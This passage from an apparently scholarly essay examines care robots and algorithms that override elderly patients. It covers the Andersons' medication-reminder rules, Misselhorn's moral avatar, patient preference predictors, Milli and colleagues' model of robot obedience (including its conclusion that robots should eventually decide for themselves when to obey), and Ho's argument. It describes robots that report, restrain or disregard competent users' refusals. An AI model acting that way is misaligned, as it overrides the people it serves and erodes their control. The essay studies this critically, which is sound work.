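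The results are the same for five hours, except that the rule treats harm as more urgent than lost benefit. When EthEl reports a refusal therefore depends heavily on which of the two the doctor records. If the doctor entered María's pain as one point of harm after five hours, EthEl would report the painkiller after two and a half hours as well, even though the drug and her reasons for refusing it would be the same. The Andersons' scenario in the assisted living facility likewise treats severe pain as harm.

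The timing is also less well founded than it looks. In the original cases, the difference in harm could only be 0, 2 or 4. Any threshold above 0 and no higher than 2 would have matched the ethicists' answers, and the program happened to select 1. Moving the threshold within that range could make EthEl report María's refusal of her essential drug almost immediately or only after five hours. The ethicists had judged whether a doctor should try again and were never asked how long a robot should wait.

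A later rule gives María less protection. The Andersons developed it specifically for medication reminders with GenEth, a program that helps an ethicist to derive principles from cases. Anderson and Anderson publish it in this form, where notifying is preferable to not notifying if at least one condition holds:

- H ≥ 1
- B ≥ 3
- H ≥ −1 and B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1

Here harm and autonomy range from −1 to +1, and benefit from −2 to +2. Once harm reaches 1, autonomy makes no difference. A robot following the 2006 rule would have left the religious patient alone, but under this one it would report him to the overseer, just as it would report someone who was confused. This is closer to real weighing, but enough harm always outweighs a refusal.

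### Who sets the numbers

María's doctor estimates the harm and the benefit, ethicists supply the verdicts from which the program learns, and María chooses none of these numbers. In the facial growth case, the result depends on the doctor's belief that depression explains the refusal. Because of that belief, the refusal scores as less than fully autonomous, and under the rule the doctor should try again. If the man had come to terms with his face, the right answer would be to accept his refusal. The only dispute is over which explanation is true, and the rule cannot settle it.

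The Andersons' main reply is that there is more agreement in ethics than people think. Difficult cases attract attention, as disasters do in the news, but ethicists agree about many ordinary ones. They expect a consensus on how machines should treat people in many of the areas where machines will be used, and think it would be unwise to let machines operate in an area without one. They also propose an "Ethical Turing Test", which checks whether a machine chooses the same action as an ethicist facing the same dilemma.

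This is a sensible restriction, but agreement about a case usually depends on how it is described. Ethicists who agree on the verdict for a depressed patient may still disagree about whether a particular patient is depressed. A test that gives the machine and the ethicist the same description won't reveal that the description is wrong. The Andersons chose medicine partly because its goal, the best possible health of the patient, is easy to defend. But María would not judge her life by that goal, and neither would Sorell and Draper, who rank autonomy above safety.

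The Andersons have also tried to assume less in advance. In a 2008 reply on the blog Moral Machines, they say their current approach is not "top-down", because it assumes no particular ethical duties. GenEth derives the relevant duties and the range of each scale from the cases it is given. This shifts some influence from the programmer to whoever selects the cases.

Explicit numbers have a clear advantage, because anyone who can see EthEl's inputs can dispute them. A nurse who decides whether to tell a doctor about a missed tablet also estimates the harm, but she rarely writes her estimate down. Leineweber and colleagues also report the argument that robots may avoid some carers' biases because they treat people consistently, whatever their age, race or gender. Consistency helps only if the inputs are fair. If a doctor overestimates the harm for every patient over eighty, the robot will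 consistently report too many of them.

### Whether harm and autonomy fit on one scale

A common objection to any such system is that harm and autonomy are too different to compare. The Andersons first tried to put everything on one scale. Their program JEREMY scored how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be for each person from −2 to +2, multiplied each score by 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 depending on how likely that effect was, and added up the results. They dropped this approach because most ethicists think this kind of utilitarianism can justify violating someone's rights.

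*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* stays closer to a single scale. It defends the view that a properly programmed machine may eventually have just one duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, or bring about enough of it. On that view, María's refusal would presumably count only insofar as respecting it affected welfare.

Adding up the duties with fixed weights could not reproduce MedEthEx's rule. Under that rule, the worker tries again when two points of harm stand against two points of autonomy, so if the weights were fixed, a point of harm must weigh more than a point of autonomy. But then the four points of harm in the religious patient's case would easily outweigh his three points of autonomy, and the worker would have to press him. The learned rule avoids this because a fully autonomous refusal blocks the action completely.

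This answers part of the objection, since the rule can give autonomy a special status without setting a fixed ratio between it and the other duties. But the scores within each duty are still crude, because Anderson and colleagues combine an effect's intensity, its duration and the number of people it affects into one level. A night of severe pain and a month of mild nausea could get the same score, even though María might much prefer one to the other.

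### Considered and confused refusals

The 2006 rule works only if someone knows whether a refusal is fully autonomous. With MedEthEx, a health worker who has talked to the patient can judge this. EthEl has to act without a health worker, and the inputs the Andersons list for it concern the drug and the time, not the person's reasons for refusing.

María might refuse a blood thinner in her first year with the robot because she hates the bruising and accepts the risk of another stroke. In her tenth year, she might refuse it because she wrongly believes she took it at breakfast. The first refusal may be fully autonomous and the second is not, but EthEl detects only the refusal. A robot that backs off when she refuses painkillers but insists on essential drugs would treat both refusals the same way.

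A machine that could talk to María might ask her why she is refusing. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* suggests that carebots will need to gauge users' intentions, including by recognising sarcasm, and to know when to dispense medication that a patient hasn't requested. Asking would probably reveal the mistake about breakfast, but it would be less reliable with someone like the chemotherapy patient, who might give a clear explanation based on a belief that he has no cancer. A machine that had learned María's values over the years might notice that a refusal was out of character.

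The best defence of EthEl is that it does not need to work this out itself, because when it cannot tell, it can bring in a human who can. This is convincing only if the overseer asks María for her reasons and respects a considered refusal. If the message goes to Matthew, he may just ring her and tell her to take the tablet.

### Whether notifying someone is an interference

Anderson and Anderson score notifying an overseer as −1 on autonomy and not notifying as +1. In slides hosted by Internet2 (2017), they and the roboticist Vincent Berenz score warning a patient as −1 and notifying as −2. That ranking seems right, because a warning stays between the patient and the machine, while a report gives someone else information about her body and behaviour that she cannot take back.

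How much María loses depends on who gets the report and what they can do with it. A nurse in a care facility may stop by and ask how she is feeling, while Matthew may treat a third missed dose as proof that she can no longer live alone. A fixed score for notifying doesn't reflect this difference. Letting her choose the recipient in advance would help, as the focus groups would have let Louis choose whom his robot called after a fall. If she has freely agreed to the reports, they are not paternalistic on Dworkin's definition.

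*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2019) applies the Andersons' approach to a simulated and a physical robot, which have more to do than the robot in their earlier work. The actions in the slides include charging, looking for tasks, engaging with the patient, reminding, warning and notifying, and the duties include preventing long periods of immobility. A robot with these duties could also override a wish to sit still and be left alone, so the question of who sets the numbers now covers much more of María's day.

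The project's website, Machine Ethics, lists more recent work on explanation in a value-driven agent, on incorporating public opinion in policy decisions, and on computational ethics. Explanation is a strength of the approach because the Andersons can trace an action to the condition that triggered it and to the cases behind that condition. If María asks why the robot reported her, it could cite the harm her doctor entered and the case of a man who refused chemotherapy. If she replied that her situation is nothing like his, she would need a person with the authority to change the entry.

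## Acting on the person's values as the machine has learned them

EthEl acts on numbers that María's doctor entered and on verdicts that ethicists gave. Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, considers this a form of paternalism, because the people who need care have no part in deciding what matters in their care. She adopts the philosopher John Rawls's idea that reasonable people may weigh the same moral considerations differently, and concludes that people have a right to make their own moral decisions, above all when those decisions mainly affect them. The Andersons have tried giving some weight to public opinion, but in her view this only adds the majority's opinion to the experts'.

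Misselhorn would rather have the machine learn María's values and act on them. This seems to resolve the dispute between those who would follow her orders and those who would weigh them against harm, because the machine would weigh autonomy and harm as María does.

### The moral avatar

Care machines could let people stay in their own homes for longer, but only if the machines can work without constant human supervision. A machine alone with María will have to settle moral questions without human help, such as how long to leave her in peace when she has not moved. Misselhorn concludes that it needs a limited capacity for moral decisions. It would choose among its options by moral criteria, much as a chess program chooses moves, but it would not be conscious or bear responsibility.

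The Utilibot, an older proposal by Christopher Cloos, is an example of what she wants to avoid. It would track its user's pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs and choose the action likely to do the most for the user's health and wellbeing. It might notice the start of María's second stroke, but it would give no weight to her dislike of being watched.

Misselhorn's alternative would work like this:

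1. The designers start with a fixed set of values, such as life, bodily health and being able to form one's own idea of a good life. She takes these from the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which identifies what people need in order to flourish and are morally entitled to.
2. Interviews or focus groups with people who need care make the values more specific.
3. The machine shows its new user scenarios in which the values conflict, and she chooses. One scenario might ask whether it should constantly report her medical data to a hospital.
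4. The machine infers from her choices how she ranks the values, and applies this "value profile" to new situations. It will intervene less obtrusively for someone who prizes autonomy and worries little about her health.
5. The user judges its decisions as they live together, and it revises the profile. She can also override it.

Misselhorn calls the result a moral avatar, an extension of the user's moral character. She thinks it might protect María's autonomy better than carers or relatives, who may be tempted to impose their own views. A follower of Kant could object that people give up part of their autonomy when they hand moral decisions to a machine. Misselhorn replies that the avatar decides only where its user cannot, and that working through the scenarios exercises the user's moral judgement. She prefers this rather cumbersome procedure to having the machine learn silently from the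 user's behaviour, which might invade the privacy of someone who values it highly.

The avatar would be useful when María is asleep or has forgotten something. It is less clear what it should do when her profile conflicts with a refusal, for example if she put health first in the scenarios but refuses her tablet today. Misselhorn writes in one place that users must be able to override decisions that do not fit their profile, and in another that they must be able to correct the system at any time. If only the first requirement applied, the machine might treat María's refusal as the mistake. Under the second, her refusal stands, and the avatar behaves much like the robot that Sorell and Draper want.

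A perfect profile would not make the machine's interference less paternalistic. On Dworkin's definition, someone who interferes with a person without their consent in order to promote that person's own values is still a paternalist. María may reasonably prefer a paternalist who shares her values to one who doesn't, but she has not agreed to either.

Misselhorn intends the avatar for people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired. It might therefore suit María in her first year with the robot, if the stroke has left her judgement intact, but not in her tenth.

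### Predicting what an incapacitated patient would want

Medical ethicists have developed a similar idea for patients who can no longer decide for themselves. Proxies who use substituted judgment are often wrong about what the patient would have chosen. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports that proxies do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best, even under ideal research conditions. Many proxies also find the responsibility very distressing.

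The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed an algorithm to help predict what treatment a particular patient would want. Researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments and find out how their answers vary with characteristics such as age, gender and religion. The algorithm would then base its prediction on the patient's own characteristics. Critics replied that this fails to respect the patient, because her age and religion are not her reasons for wanting a treatment.

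Earp and his co-authors try to meet this objection with a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. They would further train a large language model on text by or about the patient, which could include her emails, health records, answers to questionnaires and choices in experiments that force people to make trade-offs. Relatives and doctors could then ask the model what she would want. It would also predict how she would want others to reach the decision, and how certain she would be.

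One example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether to continue tube feeding. A survey might show that most young women like her would refuse tube feeding, while her own writing suggested she would want it.

Some critics say that a machine cannot appreciate the reasons behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody asks this of human proxies. If a man tells his daughter that he would never want a ventilator, she can pass this on without knowing why. In a later reply to their critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) add that a model could cite its evidence, such as an old email in which the patient wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in such a state. This would be more useful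 than a bare prediction, because a relative who saw the email might know that the patient later changed his mind.

Writing before the P4 proposal, Ferrario, Gloeckler and Biller-Andorno (2023) objected in *Ethics of the algorithmic prediction of goal of care preferences* that it was still unclear how AI should support decisions that often need input from clinicians and loved ones, and that nobody had yet used such a predictor in clinical practice. They do not reject prediction altogether, but blame the lack of progress on the absence of a structured approach to its epistemological, ethical and practical problems. In *It takes a village to build a good algorithm*, a short article for a general audience, Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and Gloeckler (2022) write that algorithms need not include patients' values as long as patients can take part in the choice themselves.

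Biller-Andorno has since criticised the P4 more directly. Earp and colleagues report that she and her co-authors think language models are not accurate enough for clinical use. She and her co-authors also argue that a P4 should demonstrably do better than proxies if it is to challenge them or settle their disputes. That demand is fair, because a family split over S's feeding tube would probably treat the prediction as a casting vote. The commentary *Artificial intelligence paternalism* (2023) finds a risk of paternalism in Ferrario's own framework and calls for safeguards before anyone deploys such algorithms. In *Patient preference predictors revisited*, Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) treat the remaining obstacle as one of design, since a predictor has to be useful to clinicians in practice, for example when a patient with a severe brain injury needs a quick decision.

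### Tests of prediction

In April 2026, the P4's proposers had still not finished and tested a detailed prototype. The closest test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information that health records are likely to contain, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners. Accuracy reached 70.6%, which is at or above typical estimates for human proxies.

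This is a real improvement on a spouse's guesses, but the model was still wrong about roughly three people in ten. It also predicted the answer to only one question, and it used survey data rather than anyone's emails.

In another study that Earp and his co-authors describe, researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind gave a language model interviews with 1,052 people about their lives. The resulting agents matched the participants' answers to a general social survey about 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. The 85% is relative to the participants' own consistency, so if they repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the agents would have matched 68%.

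*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports less encouraging results from a study in which language models imitated particular people. The models predicted less than 60% of those people's individual choices. The human participants, but not the models imitating them, chose an option more often when a slightly worse version of it was also available (the attraction effect).

None of these tests concerned the choices that María makes at home. They also compared predictions with what people say while they are well, and people may choose differently when they are ill. Nobody can ask an incapacitated patient whether the prediction was right. A language model's answers can also sound equally confident whether they are based on a lot of evidence or very little. Earp and colleagues want a P4 to calculate and report its uncertainty before doctors rely on it.

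### When a helper should follow an order

Once a machine has an estimate of what María wants, it needs a rule for when she orders something else. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem mathematically. One of its examples is a self-driving car, which should obey an owner who takes the wheel because the car is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

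In one model, a person gives a robot a series of orders, and each time the robot can obey or do something else. The robot has no aims besides the person's. The value of an action to her is a weighted sum of its features, which at home might include warmth, quiet and company. She knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from her orders, which are sometimes mistaken. The probability that she orders an action is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's value to her and β measures how erratic she is. If opening a window is worth 2 to her and leaving it shut is worth 0, she will order it opened 98% of the time when β is 0.5, but only 73% of the time when β is 2.

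Milli and her co-authors prove several results about this model:

- A robot can do better for the person than simple obedience only if it sometimes disobeys.
- The best robot averages over the weights that are still plausible, given all her orders so far, and picks the action with the highest expected value. On average this never does worse than obeying her.
- That robot always obeys if and only if she always orders what is best for her.
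- The more erratic she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, although it learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence.

The last result is uncomfortable when applied to dementia, because it implies that the case for ignoring María grows stronger as she makes more mistakes. But the result holds only if the robot has the right model of her.

Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten possible actions and ten features to test what happens when the robot's model of the person is wrong. When the model left out features she cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse for her than a robot that always obeyed. When the model included extra features that did not matter to her, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. The researchers therefore recommend erring toward models with too many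 features rather than too few.

They also propose a test of the robot's model. If the model is right, a robot that adopts whichever weights make an order most probable should nearly always agree with the first order it hears. It can therefore obey for a trial period and check, for each order, whether it would have done the same based on that order alone. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders helped robots whose models lacked features and did not harm the others' performance in the long run. The team concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

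Designers could easily leave out the value María places on having her own way. In the model, her order is only evidence about which outcome is best for her. If Mill was right that free choice has value in itself, a robot built on this model will disobey too often, however well it predicts which outcomes she likes. The designers could add free choice as a feature, but would still have to decide how to detect it and how much other good it could outweigh.

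### María at the door

An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. María is heading for the front door in the evening, and the robot estimates a probability of 0.3 that she is confused. Letting her go is worth +4 if she is lucid and −10 if she is confused, because she may get lost. Stopping her is worth 0.

Without more information, letting her go is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.2, so the robot should stop her. But it could first ask her where she is going, and open the door only if her answer suggests that she is lucid. Suppose that her answer is a correct guide to her state with probability q. If she is lucid, the robot lets her go with probability q and gains 4. If she is confused, it wrongly lets her go with probability 1 − q and loses 10. Following her answer is therefore worth

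0.7 × 4q − 0.3 × 10(1 − q) = 5.8q − 3,

which is better than stopping her when q is above about 0.52.

| q | Value of following her answer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.10 | Stop her |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | Follow her answer |
| 0.70 | 1.06 | Follow her answer |
| 0.90 | 2.22 | Follow her answer |

Listening to María is worthwhile even if her answers are only slightly more reliable than a coin toss, but the robot has to make its own estimate of q. If her answers are right 90% of the time and the robot thinks the figure is 50%, it will stop her every evening. It is also unlikely to discover the error, because she never gets the chance to go out and come home safely. If it overestimates q, it will probably find out, though perhaps only because María has got lost.

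To estimate q from experience, the robot would have to know on which evenings María was lucid, and it asked the question because it did not know. Someone else has to judge her lucidity independently, for example a nurse who talks to her on several evenings without seeing the robot's assessment.

A single figure for the reliability of María's answers can also mislead. Suppose she always explains convincingly that she is going to see a friend. Because she is lucid 70% of the time, her answer is right 70% of the time, and according to the table the robot should seemingly follow it. But the robot would then let her go every evening, which is worth −0.2, not 1.06. The formula assumes that her answers are equally reliable whether she is lucid or confused, but here they are right only when she is lucid.

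The value of 0 for stopping her is also questionable, because it implies that a lucid woman is no worse off when she finds herself shut in. If being shut in while lucid has a value of −2, stopping her every evening is worth 0.7 × −2 = −1.4. Simply opening the door, at −0.2, is then better than stopping her, and the robot would have kept her in because its designers had left out how much she minds.

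### Values that change

The proofs about obedience assume that a person's preferences stay the same, and María's will probably change over ten years. Suppose she has the same number of visitors every year, turns away 90% of them for nine years, and welcomes all of them in the tenth. At the end of the tenth year, a robot that gave every visit equal weight would estimate that she prefers to be alone 81% of the time, and it might well treat her new sociability as a series of mistakes. A robot that counted only the past month would soon detect the change, but it would also adopt whatever she wanted during two weeks of fever and confusion.

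Misselhorn expects people to rank values differently as they age, in ways younger people may find hard to imagine, so she wants the avatar to keep revising the profile. But revision depends on María being able to judge what the machine has done. When she no longer can, the engineers must either freeze her profile or update it from behaviour that may reflect her illness. They have to decide whether her earlier or her present wishes should count, because that question can't be answered by a learning method.

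*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review that found most patients' preferences about end-of-life care are stable, but about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably. It adds that human proxies have the same problem and are no more reliable than chance. That comparison is a good defence of using a prediction for a single decision in hospital. At home, though, María is awake, and a visitor may notice that she has changed and ask her about it.

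### A predicted yes

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided if she had capacity, and a moral claim, that others ought to decide accordingly. A predictor can help only with the factual question. Even if the machine predicts with 95% certainty that María would let Matthew read her messages, he must still ask her while she can answer, because her saying yes is what gives him permission. *Artificial Intelligence and Delegated Decision-Making* argues similarly that, for patients who cannot answer, even very accurate predictions reconstruct "probabilities, not authorship".

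There is a stronger case that María consents to the moral avatar than to a model trained on her old emails, because she sets the avatar up herself. Her choices in the scenarios could count as advance permission, but only for what she had in mind. If she ranked health above privacy while thinking of a hospital, she has not agreed that Matthew should hear about every stumble.

The P4's proposers also want people to choose in advance whether anyone may use a predictor and what data may go into it. For patients who never chose, the proposers list options ranging from asking a proxy to going ahead without prior consent, and endorse none of them. They cite a study in which only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often do not know what patients want. This shows that many patients care about accuracy, but it does not show that they would accept a machine's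 guess.

A P4's purpose also makes the idea risky to use with people who can still decide. Earp and colleagues say that it should identify treatments that fit a patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen otherwise. They would not withhold a drip from an unconscious patient merely because a morbid fear of needles would have made him refuse it. That is reasonable for an unconscious patient, but María is refusing her blood thinner out loud, and a home system with the same purpose could dismiss her dislike of bruises as an irrational fear. *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023) raises the broader worry that preference predictors might lead doctors to overrule the considered wishes of competent patients.

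### Preferences the machine has helped to form

A machine that learns from María's behaviour also affects it. If it wrongly stops her at the door on several evenings when she is lucid, and she gives up trying, it may infer that she no longer wants to go out. Its predictions will then become more accurate, because her behaviour is easy to predict when she stays in her chair. The obedience model leaves this out, since in that model nothing the robot does can change what the person wants.

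Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style have suggested that a P4 could fill in a person's advance directive, which she would then correct or approve while she still has capacity. Her approval would turn the prediction into something she had agreed to. But people often accept whatever is already filled in. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* describes an earlier experiment in which more people took green electricity when it was the default than when they had to opt in. María might sign the machine's version for the same reason, so it would be better to ask her the important questions before showing her the draft.

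People's wishes always depend partly on their surroundings, and Matthew or a nursing home would influence María too. The robot poses a further problem because it could create a preference in her that is then used to justify what it does. Matthew could guard against this by keeping a record of what María wanted before the robot arrived, and by having someone talk to her regularly while it is switched off. The robot should also log each time it stops her. If she gives up going to the door, someone needs to check what the robot did in the month before.

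## Whether a machine may override people where a human carer may

Suppose the robot is right that María is confused, and it stops her at the front door. A passing neighbour might have done the same, and few people would blame him. Even if the robot judged her state as well as he did, it might still lack his justification.

### Paternalism without intentions

Under Dworkin's definition, paternalism must be motivated by the belief that interfering with someone will do them good. A robot has no motives, so it cannot meet this requirement. Ghosh and colleagues accept this but think robots can still carry out paternalistic acts. Their definition of robot-mediated paternalism requires an intention to benefit the user, held by whoever designed, bought or set up the robot.

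The definition covers a robot's methods as well as its overall purpose. Someone may not want a robot to make her eat healthily. Or she may want that, but object when it alerts her to every lapse or collects information about her routines.

Some acts are harder to trace to an intention. The intention is plain if a designer wrote a rule that keeps the door shut after dark, but if the robot learned to keep it shut from María's past behaviour, perhaps nobody foresaw that it would. The act is still paternalistic, because someone put a machine in her home to protect her and left it to work out when to interfere. If the door jams because of a faulty sensor, María is just as shut in, but that is an accident rather than paternalism.

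### Who owes María an explanation

A robot can ask María for permission, record her answer and tell her why it acted. The duty to do these things has to rest with people, because nobody can hold a robot to account if it fails.

Ghosh and colleagues want to judge a robot's behaviour in the context of the human-led design process that produced it. This puts much of the duty on designers, who decide whether the robot can ask before it acts and explain itself afterwards. If they leave these functions out, Matthew cannot add them. But Matthew brought the robot into the house and later connected the locks, so he has to ask María about both. The company that runs the system has to tell her what each update does, because only the company knows.

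*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) gives a reason not to let the robot do the asking, even if Matthew would prefer it. A social robot can seem to be both a companion and a calculating computer, and this combination gives it an authority that may undermine the user's informed consent. The paper also argues that a human supervisor may not be enough of a safeguard, because relying on the computer's recommendations is convenient. A nurse who routinely approves what the robot proposes has not really made the decision, though the company could still name her as the person responsible.

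### Ho's argument

The philosopher Tsung-Hsing Ho, in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* (2022), argues that a robot can have less justification than a human for the very same act. He has in mind robots that work without supervision and follow moral rules as well as people do, but have no emotions, consciousness or sense of self. Some robot ethicists judge moral agency purely by behaviour. On that view, it is natural to accept what Ho calls the equivalence thesis, which is that the same moral reasons are available to humans and robots in the same circumstances. He rejects the thesis in five steps:

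1. Whether an act is justified depends on all the reasons for and against it, and some reasons belong only to particular people. A mother may be allowed to make her obese seven-year-old lose weight when his doctor is not, because she is his mother.
2. Humans have relationships with one another by default, even with strangers. P. F. Strawson argued in "Freedom and Resentment" that people expect respect and goodwill from each other, and respond with gratitude, resentment or forgiveness. These responses are "reactive attitudes".
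3. Reactive attitudes give people reasons to act. If Jane falls on the stairs, a stranger called Charlie has a reason to show concern and offer help, even if she waves him away. Ho calls this a human-relative reason.
4. A robot has no emotions and no will, so it is not a party to such relationships by default and does not have this reason.
5. A human who interferes for someone's good therefore has one more reason than a robot in the same position. The equivalence thesis is false, and some paternalistic acts may be permissible for humans but not for robots.

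Ho uses "reason" to mean a fact that counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone has it in mind. Robots can have reasons in this sense, and a robot that ignores a drowning girl has done wrong. Stronger reasons can also outweigh the human-relative reason. If Jane says she can manage, Charlie should not pull her to her feet, but he may ask again.

How much the argument forbids depends on how strong the human-relative reason is. Suppose, for simplicity, that the weights of reasons add up. Let W be the weight of the benefit to María of staying in, A the weight of her wish to go out, and H the weight of the human-relative reason. The neighbour may stop her if W + H is greater than A, but the robot may stop her only if W alone is greater than A. Their permissions differ only when A is at least W but less than W + H. If H is usually small, as the example of asking Jane twice suggests, there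 will be few such cases.

In Ho's main example, Tom is seriously ill, in great pain and determined to kill himself. In one version robots stop him, and in the other a passer-by called Rachel does, after failing to talk him out of it. Ho supposes that both interventions are justified, but finds it less awful for Tom if Rachel stops him, because she acts out of care. Tom can also resent her, which may release some of his anger, whereas resenting a robot is pointless. Humans can also apologise and forgive each other afterwards.

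He illustrates the same frustration with a scene from the film *I, Robot*. A robot rescues a detective from drowning because he has a 45% chance of survival and a girl has 11%, although he keeps telling it to save her instead. The example is awkward because the detective's complaint is largely about the girl. The robot chose the person it was more likely to save, which is not paternalism on Dworkin's definition.

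Ho makes a similar argument about blame. He uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that blaming someone means treating their action as damaging one's relationship with them. Since a robot has no such relationship to damage, Ho concludes that it always meddles when it blames a human, though other reasons might still justify the meddling. Care-O-bot's displeased face would presumably count as meddling too.

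### Objections and replies

Ho accepts that a robot may be the better choice if a task is dangerous or the robot is more capable. He replies that these advantages depend on the situation, whereas the human-relative reason is available to humans in general.

Critics might also say that people form relationships with robots, much as they do with pets. Ho answers that dogs have emotions and can be loyal, whereas a robot has a relationship with someone only if that person chooses to give it one, rather as a parent adopts a child. He adds that an owner who makes this choice is willing to let the robot interfere, so the interference is not paternalistic. But choosing a relationship does not imply accepting interference. María might grow fond of the robot without agreeing that it may keep her indoors, just as people who marry do not consent to everything a spouse may later do for their good.

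A further objection is that the robot only passes on the goodwill of the people who deploy it, so all paternalism is human. Ho agrees that goodwill can reach someone through a robot, but he denies that this is the same as acting in person. If a father buys the best robot to bring up his daughter, she may reasonably feel that he does not love her enough, even if the robot is better at raising her than he is. Ho makes an exception for a father who has a good reason not to raise her himself. Matthew may have such a reason, since he lives several hours away and María has turned away the nurse.

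Finally, someone who judges agency by behaviour might also judge goodwill by behaviour, and say that a robot that acts kindly is kind. Ho replies that such a robot ought to count as a person, and his argument is only about robots that are not persons.

His account of Tom and Rachel has a weakness that these objections don't cover. He says reasons can justify an act whatever the agent is thinking, yet he also says Rachel's act is better because of the care behind it. A tired carer who restrains a resident because it is the next job on her list has the human-relative reason, as all humans do, but she isn't acting out of care. If care makes the difference, her act is no better than the robot's.

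The point about resentment is also weaker than it looks. Ho says that anger at a robot is empty, but he also says that Tom ought to resent the people who deployed it, which would give Tom's anger a target. María can likewise ring Matthew and shout at him, but she has no one in the room who might listen and let her go.

### When the robot is the only carer present

Ho mostly compares a robot with a human who could act in its place, but at two in the morning in María's house, either the robot intervenes or nobody does. Under his argument, the robot may still intervene. It lacks one of the reasons a neighbour would have, but in an emergency it doesn't need that reason. If the kitchen is on fire, the danger justifies leading María out, and the fact that nobody else can do it is a further reason for the robot to act.

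The argument matters more for small things. If María dozes off in her armchair and wants to stay there, though she will have a sore back tomorrow, a visiting carer might fuss until she goes to bed. On Ho's view the robot has less reason to fuss, so it could mention her back once and leave her alone. Someone who lived with a machine would then be fussed over less than someone who lived with her daughter, and many people would prefer that.

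The robot could also fetch a human, as the Andersons' robot does when it tells a nurse about a refused tablet. This fits Ho's view well if the human responds in time and talks to María before deciding. If nobody is ever available, the criticism belongs with the people who planned her care that way. Like the father who bought a robot, they have to show that they had a good reason.

### When the person resents the goodwill

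María may be sure that Matthew means well, and may dislike the alerts precisely because they show his worry. Disabled people know this problem, and Ghosh and colleagues describe ableist paternalism as often benevolent or sympathetic. If Jane used a wheelchair, for example, Charlie might be the third stranger that day to take hold of the handles and say he was glad to help.

Ho would answer that this is inappropriate in the circumstances and that Jane's wishes outweigh Charlie's reason. But it is odd to think that being human gives Charlie any extra reason to go on after she has refused. His goodwill gives him a reason to offer help, and at least as much reason to accept her refusal once she has declined.

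Strawson's framework supports this reply, because people expect respect from each other as well as goodwill. A neighbour who overrides María can insult her in a way that a robot cannot. So a human has an extra reason not to interfere as well as an extra reason to do so, and Ho does not show that the reason to interfere is stronger. This difference between humans and robots may partly explain why some people would rather have a robot help them with intimate care.

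### Experiments on forced medication

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, in *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2022), first interviewed 30 residents of care homes in southern Finland, aged 69 to 97. The interviewer read them a story in which a robot nurse medicates a patient by force. The residents mostly reacted with aversion and fear. They were so concerned about the patient's loss of autonomy that many forgot the nurse was a robot.

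When the interviewer asked about a human nurse who did the same thing, the residents disagreed. Some found the nurse's behaviour more disturbing, because a human would know what she was doing. Many others preferred a human, who could at least explain herself or ask the doctor what the order meant. A man of 85 said he would rather trust another person, "a mammal like me". The wish for someone to argue with only partly matches Ho's point, and it is close to a complaint about domination.

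The team then ran four experiments with a story set in 2035. A doctor orders a nurse, Lena, to make sure that a patient takes a drug, because the patient might otherwise be in danger. Lena has information that the drug is not absolutely necessary. She either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the doctor and leaves the patient alone. Each participant read one version, with either a human or a robot Lena, and rated her conduct from 1 to 7 on ten items. The last column of the table gives the difference between the average ratings of the human and robot nurses when they used force.

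| Where | Participants analysed | What else varied | How far the robot scored below the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library in Espoo | 135 | Nothing | 0.97 |
| Online | 981 | Whether Lena was good at her job | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not |
| Library in Helsinki | 267 | Whether the patient died the next day | 0.56 if alive, 0.70 if dead |
| Online | 500 | Whether the doctor was human or an AI | About 0.7 |

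Laakasuo and colleagues report a difference of 1.44 for the last experiment, but judging by the accompanying statistics, this is the sum of the differences for the two kinds of doctor. They also report a total of 2,150 participants for the four experiments, but the figures for the separate experiments add up to 2,103 people recruited and 1,883 analysed.

When Lena respected the refusal, participants did not consistently rate the robot below the human, whereas a general dislike of robots would have lowered its ratings in both cases. The effect is modest, though. The combination of robot and force accounted for about 2% to 6% of the variation in ratings. Participants mostly preferred a nurse who respected the refusal, but if the human Lena was bad at her job, they rated her higher for obeying the doctor, perhaps because they did not trust her to decide for herself. An additional version of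 that experiment found the same preference when she was unlikeable. If the patient died the next day, participants rated the human Lena about equally whether or not she had used force.

In the first three experiments a human doctor orders the drug, so the robot's act is not strictly machine paternalism. Only the robot that obeys an AI doctor comes close. The difference between the robot and the human was about the same whether the doctor was human or AI.

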